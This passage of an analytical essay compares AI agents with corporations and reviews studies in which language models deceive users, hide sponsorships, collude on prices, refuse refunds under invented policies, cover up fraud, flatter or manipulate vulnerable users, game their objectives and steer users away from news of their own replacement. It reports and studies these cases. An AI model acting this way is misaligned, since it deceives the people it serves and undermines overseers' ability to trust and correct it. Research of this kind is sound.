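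A reader replied below the post that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI as an illustration. That is a fair defence of the first four steps, but it means conceding the sixth. Chiang later claimed more broadly that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. If this were true of AI agents, unassigned goals would add very little risk. The AISI exercise fits that view poorly because it had no commercial purpose.

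Another reader pointed out that profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build dangerous AI. If so, step 6 is a false choice, because making companies behave better is also a way of making AI safer.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to test the usual argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under this argument, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, and their goals will probably be very bad for people, because good goals are hard to specify and hard to train into a system. Such systems would then take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

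Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly human values, and they have more ability and resources than individuals do. The same reasoning would imply that corporations will probably destroy humanity, which few people believe. One could object that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to do so. Grace answers that the case for AI risk should then state these conditions and show that AI systems will differ on them. She still thinks extinction from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

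This objection is weaker when the harm is steering people. The reasoning implies that corporations would influence people in harmful ways to make money, and they sometimes do. This is some evidence that goal-directed AI would also steer people harmfully, but it doesn't show how badly.

### How AI systems could differ from corporations

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website explaining AI alignment, examines which superhuman abilities corporations have. A company can divide the design of an airliner among thousands of engineers and produce something far better than any of them could alone. This doesn't work for every task. In 2010, for example, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go much better than the best Go player it employed.

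AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between collective intelligence, speed of thought and quality of thought. Corporations have a good deal of collective intelligence, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little a company gains by collecting many ideas and choosing the best. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If people think independently and the company always recognises the best idea, its average score depends on the number of people asked:

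| People asked | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |

Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement than the last. Real companies probably gain even less, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers can overlook a good idea.

Hiring more people also lets a company finish more work in a day, but it does not speed up a single decision. It may even slow decisions down, since more people have to agree. This slowness makes corporations easier to control, because governments sometimes act before corporations do.

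Corporations don't act with one mind either. An executive may give up profit to avoid personal legal trouble, and some managers are lazy. Companies also face other companies, governments and a public, all made up of people who think just as fast. These pressures often fall on individuals. Arbital gives the example of a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The people who arranged the killing would take the greatest legal risks, while much of the benefit would go to others.

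Arbital contrasts corporations with a "paperclip maximiser", an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Many of the differences it lists would matter a great deal for such a system, but only some apply to the AI agents in use in 2026.

| Possible difference from a corporation | Does it hold for agents in 2026? |
|---|---|
| **Thinks and acts faster than people** | Yes for much reading, writing and coding, but agents still wait for people to reply |
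| **Runs as many copies of one system** | Yes, but the copies don't always behave alike or cooperate perfectly |
| **Pursues one goal consistently** | Partly, since agents can persist at a task, but evidence of goals that last across tasks is weaker |
| **Improves its own basic algorithms** | Partly, since models help to write code for new models, but people decide what to train |
| **Invents tactics that no person has imagined** | In games such as Go, but the fake identities in the AISI exercise were a familiar human trick |
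| **Gains a decisive lead over every rival** | No, this needs a far more capable system |
| **Needs no human cooperation** | No, agents depend on computers, money and accounts that people can cut off |

Speed and copying would make an agent more effective whether a company chose its goal or nobody did. They add to the harm that better tools could do, but they are little evidence of how much harm a goal nobody chose would do. The differences that would make such a goal far worse than a corporate one are mostly found in systems that do not yet exist. Corporations are therefore a better comparison for today's agents than Arbital's contrast with a paperclip maximiser suggests.

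The comparison with corporations may hold less well as AI agents become more capable. Grace observes that people with bad values usually behave tolerably because the law and other people give them reasons to. She thinks these incentives probably work on a narrower range of values in more capable agents. Even a company that cheats its customers needs staff, suppliers and courts, and an AI system that needed none of them would have less reason to compromise.

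Step 6 has lost some of its support. When Chiang and Stross wrote, they could reasonably say that corporations existed and AI agents with their own goals did not. AI agents have since pressured people without being asked to, as in the AISI exercise, although they were pursuing tasks that people had set.

### Whether staff refusal restrains companies

Arbital notes that even a tobacco company consists of people, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. This gives more protection when a plan needs more people and less when the company can easily replace them. Suppose a plan needs 20 employees, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The plan then has a 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, chance of going ahead. If the company can try one replacement for each person who refuses, and replacements are equally likely to refuse, the chance rises to (1 − 0.05²)<sup>20</sup>,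 or about 95%. Replacing employees, as Stross says companies can, therefore removes most of the protection in this example.

If 20 copies of one AI model did the work and all made the same decision, the chance would also be 95%, because there would be only one opportunity to refuse. Real copies vary more than that. In most runs of the AISI exercise, the agents took no unsanctioned action, but in some they did. Still, a flaw in a model's training is likely to affect many copies at once, whereas employees have different upbringings and loyalties.

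People at a company have less reason to refuse to pursue an engagement target than to refuse to turn everything into paperclips, because an engagement target doesn't threaten the people who set it. The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook's ranking began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes in 2017. Some employees warned that this could promote harmful posts. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

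The employees did change the ranking, but it took about three years, and they did it by producing evidence rather than refusing to work. The company also gave up little, since the documents indicated that people used Facebook as much as before. Based on the same disclosures, The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg resisted some other proposed fixes because he feared that people would interact less. This fits Chiang's claim that companies don't reward insight when it conflicts with their targets.

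These examples come from one company, and they may understate what staff achieve, because designs that employees blocked early would leave little trace. Still, they suggest that employees' refusal protects people better from outrageous plans than from ordinary engagement design. Companies and AI agents differ less in ordinary steering than Arbital's reply implies. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the maintainer episode and found that knowing about a harm doesn't reliably restrain AI models either.

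### Whether AI is an agent or a tool

The comparison with corporations leads to a dispute about who is acting when software influences people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI differs from every earlier technology, such as the printing press, whose owner decides what to print, because AI can make decisions itself. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* gives social media as an early example. Companies set their algorithms to increase engagement, and the algorithms found that hatred and fear held people's attention. Nobody instructed them to spread hatred, and Harari does not think the people running Facebook or YouTube intended it.

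Harari makes the same argument about Myanmar in *Nexus* (2024). In 2017 the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, after hateful posts about them had spread on Facebook for years. Harari accepts that people wrote the posts, but he compares Facebook's algorithms to a newspaper editor rather than a printing press because they decided which posts to recommend.

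Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, rejects this view. She says that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. In her view, describing AI as a rival takes agency away from people and appears to give it to machines. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she argues that this agency actually passes to the people who design and control the machines. Schneier reaches a similar position from his work on security. He says that AIs "don't have agency" and that some person is always responsible for what they do, so laws should restrict the people and companies behind them. He adds that this may not always be true.

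Facebook's history in Myanmar gives these critics a good deal of support. Activists had warned the company for years about hatred on the platform. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. The company could have hired more reviewers or changed how it ranked posts sooner, and in November 2018 it acknowledged it had not done enough. Saying that an algorithm decided to spread hatred draws attention away from the company's choices.

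The ranking software also needed very little agency to do what Harari describes. If a moderator removed a hateful post, the software would show the post with the next-highest score. It would not look for another way to spread hatred. Harari is probably right that nobody at Facebook asked for hatred, but spreading it as an unwanted side effect doesn't mean the software had that as a goal.

The agent in the AISI exercise fits the word "tool" less well. It chose its own way of pressuring the maintainer and then tried to cover its tracks. Whether or not it could reflect on its conduct in Margaryan's sense, someone who thought of it as a tool would have predicted its behavior poorly. The agent's choices don't shift responsibility away from its developer or operator. A company can be to blame for releasing a system that chooses its own methods, just as a dog's owner can be to blame for a bite.

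Calling AI a tool can also give companies an excuse. A company accused of spreading hatred could say that its algorithm behaved unexpectedly, or that it built a neutral tool that other people misused. Both defences leave out the company's decision to rank by engagement and to keep doing so after people complained.

Harari expects AI to gain power inside human institutions rather than by rebelling from outside them. He compares it to a tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system. An AI agent inside a company could likewise use the company's money, customers and legal standing, whoever set its goal.

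## What happens when a company's goals are given to language models

An AI agent inside a company will usually start with a goal that the company gave it. Researchers have tested what language models do when given the goal of favouring a sponsor, making a profit or winning users' approval. These tests give a company's goal to a new tool, so they are the best evidence that AI agents would mostly extend what companies already do. But the models also did things that no one had asked for, and a real company would have wanted to stop some of them.

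### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began a trial of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that within six weeks the trial was earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT. The ads may appear below answers for some users of the free and Go plans. OpenAI states that it labels the ads, separates them visually from the answer and doesn't let them influence it. Advertisers pay by the view or by the click, and an auction selects ads mainly by how well they fit the conversation. No company has publicly documented an auction for space inside the generated text.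 As of November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). It found that ChatGPT kept its ads separate from its answers.

An ad inside a chatbot's answer is more worrying than one below it, because the reader may take it for advice. An ad below the answer works much like an ad beside a search result. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, cite evidence that people can find ads hard to recognise when a model blends them subtly into its answer. They propose that the model finish its answer before the platform inserts fixed, labelled ads between passages. In their small survey of 48 people, 31 called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable.

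Agents can also pick up ads from the outside tools they use to search or shop. The model reads the text a tool returns, and some tool operators put paid items in that text. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly reachable tool servers and found evidence of ads on 579 of them (0.57%). Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Users see a label only if the model passes it on. The practice is still rare, but it could lead an agent to give sponsored advice without its user or developer knowing.

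### A nudge towards the dearer flight

OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of its answers matters because a short instruction can change what a model recommends. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) suggested favouring those airlines but left the decision to the model.

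A user then asked for help choosing between two flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other, with a comparable schedule, cost $500 to $700. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of users who seemed poor.

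To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth and fitted this equation:

log-odds(sponsored) = α + β × (*c<sub>n</sub>* − *c<sub>s</sub>*) / *w* + γ × *r* × *c<sub>s</sub>*

The log-odds rise as the model becomes more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. The prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights are *c<sub>n</sub>* and *c<sub>s</sub>*, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. α measures how readily the model recommends the sponsored flight regardless of the sums involved, β how much it responds to the user's loss, and γ how much it responds to the company's gain. Dividing by wealth makes the same price difference count for less when the user is richer. For example, a $750 difference is 15% of a user's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000.

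Most models responded to the user's loss, but less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 1,200 trials. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model was apparently following a cue to favour sponsors without working out what would earn the company most. An agent that did work this out could earn the company more while serving the user worse.

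In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models brought up the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, although the operator had only asked them to favour the sponsors. This omission is closer to manipulation than the recommendation is, because users cannot allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about.

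The researchers also tested how ten models responded to a user in serious financial trouble. The system prompt asked the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, but the other nine models did in at least 60% of trials, even though the condition gave them a reason to refuse.

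Wu and colleagues then told models to act only for the customer, only for the company or for both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though many did not shift fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions. They often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when the operator told them to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking became less likely to recommend it under all three instructions. A developer's training can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of an operator's goal on what a model recommends.

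The flights in these experiments differed mainly in price, whereas real travellers also care about timing and comfort. The researchers used only prompts, and a company that trained a model to favour its sponsors might get different results. No real customers took part, so the rates describe the models' advice, not what people would have bought.

### A request that mostly defeats the nudge

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten newer models whose developers have published their weights, and on two OpenAI models from the original set. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user also asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%.

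The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Another request, to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship, cut the open models' average to 2.4% without a table. Both requests include a rule for choosing, which leaves the model little room to favour anyone. A request to act as an independent travel adviser included no such rule, and the rate fell only to 20.1%. People can easily write a rule for choosing between two similar flights, but writing one for choosing a school or a medical treatment may be much harder.

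Still, the result shows one way a chatbot can be easier to resist than a feed, because users can tell a chatbot what to value in a sentence and usually can't do that with a feed's ranking software. On GPT-4o, an operator's instruction to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, and the user's request for a table worked better. This protection depends on the user suspecting a problem, and users have little reason to when a model hides its sponsorship.

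Maier and colleagues also show that the exact rates depend heavily on how the replies are classified. When three language models classified the same replies, the share of sponsored recommendations came out at 47%, 65% and 71%. An early version of the software gave 4.7% because the classifying model ran out of space before it could answer. After a request for a table, the rate stayed below 2% with all three classifiers, so the effect of the request is better established than the exact rate without it.

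The payday loan result appeared again and was stronger. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers detected promotion by searching for keywords, so a reply that warned against payday loans also counted. They estimate that such errors affect fewer than 2% of replies, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to establish that figure. They didn't test whether it would help if the user asked for a neutral comparison, and someone desperate for money is probably less likely to ask for one.

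### A year of running a vending machine

A company can also give an agent a broad target and let it choose the methods. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied this with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on business tasks. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they had 20 commercial models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told them to maximise profit. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. Agents worked alone in some runs; in others, four competed and could email one another. The researchers neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade them to.

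Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. The agents paid a fee for the text they processed, so even thinking about a refund cost money. In their reasoning logs, they shifted from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke apart when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes concludes that the misconduct was deliberate and aimed at profit.

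Soltes and Jung give examples of misconduct but do not measure how common it was. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measures this for emails between competing agents in the same simulator. The study covers 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. A language model classified each email, and ordinary code checked the email's factual claims against the simulator's records. Of these emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. False claims were the most common. One agent proposed charging $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water, to keep margins "healthy for everyone".

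About three-quarters of the agents sent such emails, and models that earned more did not send more of them. An agent's odds of replying with a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and its odds of sending one were 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock. If the chance of a misaligned reply were otherwise 10%, odds 1.65 times as high would raise it to about 15.5%. These correlations may have other causes. The emails went to other AI agents, so they don't show how often the agents would deceive a human customer.

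Newer models behaved similarly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The agents could report problems to management, but they always received the same automatic reply. Few real companies would want to run a business this way, though some may do similar things.

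A company that gives pricing agents a profit target may be able to prevent collusion with a short instruction to avoid it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) compares agents given different instructions in a simple market. Agents told to maximise profit had an average profit gain of 0.202, on a scale where 0 normally means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The gain varied widely, but it fell to 0.000 when the instructions also told the agents to avoid collusion.

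Other experiments suggest that models are more obedient employees than people are. In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), researchers told 16 models to maximise a company's profit in an invented scenario, and in a majority of instances the models hid evidence of fraud and violence to protect the company. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with human ones and found that the AI agents were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A company that replaces staff with models may therefore lose much of the restraint that employees' objections provide, even if it gives the models no new goal.

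### Training a model to win approval

Anyone at the booking site could have read the instruction to favour certain airlines. But a company can also train a model towards its goal, and then nobody writes down the resulting behaviour. For example, it might reward replies that users like, because user ratings are free and a chatbot that people like will probably attract more use. People sometimes like replies that are bad for them, and the training would reward those replies too.

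In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to give more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

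The study used four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted support for harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those urges. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, and it learned to leave out the risks. When users raised political topics, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views. In the fourth kind, users asked the model to make a travel booking, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see this. Since users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to discourage them from taking the trip, or carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

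These results assumed that every user would reward such behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, and it behaved properly with everyone else.

A calculation shows why a company might miss this. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs up to honest advice, and the other two give one only to encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 thumbs up, and giving everyone encouragement earns two. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns all 100 by giving each group the response it approves of. A manager who watches the average would see what looks like a small improvement, from 98% to 100% approval, while the model is harming the most vulnerable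 users.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model could look safer than it was. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but the model being trained sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

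The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and such clear signs may be rarer in real conversations. They also concede that the conversations with undecided users were unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it doesn't show how many real users would.

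### Competing for an audience

Companies also compete with one another for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over audiences simulated by a larger model. The small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and training favoured the messages that the simulated readers preferred.

In the main results, sales rose by 6.3% alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and vote share rose by 4.9% alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

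These are relative increases, which give little information about how common the deception was. An increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from 2% of posts to about 6%, or from 20% to about 58%. The audience also consisted entirely of language models, which may be easier or harder to mislead than people.

In Carvalho's simulation of recommenders, competition generally left people better off. The audiences in El and Zou's study, however, rewarded the message they liked best and could not check whether it was true. Competition probably helps when people can tell that a service is treating them badly, but much less when the service has pleased them by misleading them.

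### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI saw a mild version of the same problem in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

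OpenAI attributed the flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the flattery worse in some cases.

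Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released the model because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

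This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed. It fits the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was obvious enough for users to notice within days, and a model that flattered only 2% of them would probably have stayed in use longer.

### Which of these harms did the company want?

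All this behaviour began with something a company wanted, but the company would not react to all of it in the same way.

| Behaviour | What the company asked for | Its likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommending the dearer flight** | Favour the sponsors | Satisfied, because this was the request |
| **Not mentioning the sponsorship** | Favour the sponsors | Satisfied, unless a regulator objects |
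| **Ignoring requests for refunds** | Maximise profit | Depends on how many customers leave |
| **Claiming that a failed booking succeeded** | Get good ratings | Wants it stopped, because customers will find out |
| **Flattering users in ChatGPT** | Be helpful and get good ratings | OpenAI withdrew the update |

The company asked the model to recommend the more expensive option, and anyone who objects can hold the company responsible for that request. It didn't ask the model to leave out the sponsorship, but it might tolerate the omission, since it gains from it and has little reason to look for it.

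A company that cared only about profit would judge an agent's refund refusals by whether they made money. Suppose an agent refuses a $3 refund to a customer who would otherwise have brought in another $20 of profit. The refusal is profitable if the chance of losing the customer is below 15%. The company would tolerate it at a busy airport, where few customers return, but not at an office with the same customers every day, even if the agent and its instructions were identical in both places.

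People may choose broad targets because these let them benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, part of the same research as the comparison by Köbis and colleagues. People were more likely to cheat when they could hand the task to an AI agent, especially when they only had to set a general goal. A manager who tells an agent to maximise profit can later say, truthfully, that nobody told it to ignore refunds. In such cases the danger still comes from the profit motive, and the agent gives people an excuse for acting on it.

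Flattery in ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI chose users' ratings as part of the training reward, so the pressure to flatter came from a goal the company had set. But the company didn't ask for flattery and removed it once it understood what had happened, so in that respect winning approval by flattery was an unassigned goal. It is less clear whether users endorsed it, since they rewarded flattery in their ratings that many would have rejected if someone had described it to them.

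If OpenAI had liked the ratings and kept the update, the same flattery would have served a goal set by the company. Nobody may know whether a model's behaviour serves its company's goals until the company discovers the behaviour and reacts.

People who blame the profit motive can point out that OpenAI caused the flattery by rewarding approval, and that public complaints led it to reverse the change within days. People who worry about goals that nobody chose can reply that OpenAI did not foresee the flattery and that its tests missed it. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because the model did not hide it.

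The flattery also doesn't prove that GPT-4o was seeking approval. Training may have just given it a habit of praising people, much as a feed shows whatever post has the highest score. The model in the booking experiment came somewhat closer to having a goal, because it found several ways to avoid a bad rating after the tool had failed. But training had rewarded each of them. There would be stronger evidence of a learned goal if a model found new ways to win approval in situations its training had not covered.

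## How an AI system can come to pursue a goal nobody gave it

An AI system can end up pursuing something nobody asked for because its stated objective was a poor measure of what people wanted (specification gaming), because it learned the wrong goal from a sound objective (goal misgeneralisation), or because the unwanted aim helped it finish a legitimate task (instrumental subgoals). All three can produce the same behaviour, but they need different remedies.

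Suppose a company wants its assistant to help people choose a phone contract that suits them, but the assistant hides a contract's drawbacks from a customer.

| Route | Why the assistant hides the drawbacks | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification gaming** | The company counts signed contracts as a stand-in for satisfied customers, and hiding drawbacks brings more signatures | A better measure of satisfaction |
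| **Goal misgeneralisation** | The company rewards good choices, but good choices always pleased the customers in training, so the assistant learned to please | Training cases where the right advice is unwelcome |
| **Instrumental subgoal** | The assistant cannot finish its task until the customer approves, and the drawbacks might make the customer hesitate | Stronger restraints, or less pressure to finish |

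### Satisfying the letter of an objective

Specification gaming begins when someone wants a result that is hard to measure and asks for something easier to count instead. The system then finds an action that raises the count without producing the result. If this happens during training, the reward makes the system more likely to repeat the action. It can also happen after release, when a model works out from its instructions how someone will score it.

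*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unwanted action would earn a high score. In one, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model pursuing a high rating would leave out the link after talking to an angry customer, so the researchers measured how much more often the model left it out with angry customers than with friendly ones.

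In another setting, the model told a user which emails to read and which to ignore. In one email, a colleague suggested replacing the model with a better email assistant. For comparison, the researchers used a similar email about replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace messaging service. A model that told the user to ignore the first email more often than the second would be keeping the user from learning about its rival. A third setting gave the model a sales quota that it could reach only by recording invalid sales.

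Every leading model sometimes gamed its objective in most of the eight settings. The researchers also compared four open models before and after further training, mostly reinforcement learning on problems that included maths and coding. The rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, so the increase extended beyond code but was much smaller there. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

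These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made the loopholes easy to exploit. In two multiple-choice settings, they told the model which answer would score well. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test.

Developers look for loopholes in their own training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of tasks during one training run. Some coding tasks left the correct answer where the system could find it, and others were broken.

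### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, using a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

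The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward as going for the coin in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues define this failure by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed policy without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting, yet the first explanation makes its path more probable on average:

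*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>device</sub>(τ)

This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison of probabilities. An agent that crashed into the first obstacle would also score badly, but only because it had lost its skill.

A system can learn the wrong goal only if its training is varied enough to teach skills that work in new situations, and some other goal matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. These conditions are common, but they don't guarantee that a system will learn the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

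Success rates can make the fault hard to see. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay in its path.

The same thing could happen with an assistant that gives advice. Suppose the company trains its phone-contract assistant on testers who know which contract suits them. They accept the right recommendation and reject any other, and the assistant earns one point whenever a tester ends up with the right contract. The assistant would then earn the same reward whether its goal was to help the user decide well or to get the user to agree, because testers agree only to good advice. More training of this kind cannot separate the two goals.

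In this example, which uses invented figures, 70 of every 100 customers behave like the testers after release. The other 30 have almost decided on an expensive contract that doesn't suit them, and they want reassurance. If the assistant tells them the truth, 12 change their minds and 18 ignore it. If it reassures them, all 30 buy the expensive contract.

| | Customers who agree with the assistant | Customers who decide well |
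|---|---|---|
| **Either goal, in training** | 100 | 100 |
| **"Decide well", after release** | 82 | 82 |
| **"Get agreement", after release** | 100 | 70 |

The assistant that learned to get agreement has steered 12 people into a bad contract, but a manager who looked only at agreement would think it was the better of the two assistants. If *s* is the share of customers who want reassurance and *q* is the chance that honest advice changes their minds, the agreement rate rises by *s*(1 − *q*) and the share of good decisions falls by *sq*. For a given *s*, the harm is greatest when honest advice would have changed the most minds, which is also when agreement rises least. If *s* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.9, agreement rises by 3 percentage points and good decisions fall by 27.

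The company could use the remedy from CoinRun. If 20 of every 1,000 testers wanted reassurance about a bad contract, honest advice would earn 988 points and reassurance 980, so training would slightly favour honest advice. But someone has to think of including these testers and know which contract is right for them.

If the company instead gave a point for every satisfied customer, reassurance would earn 1,000 points and honesty 988. The reward itself would then favour agreement, and the fault would be specification gaming. GPT-4o's flattery is better described as specification gaming than as goal misgeneralisation, because OpenAI had made users' ratings part of the reward.

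### When a person's approval is useful

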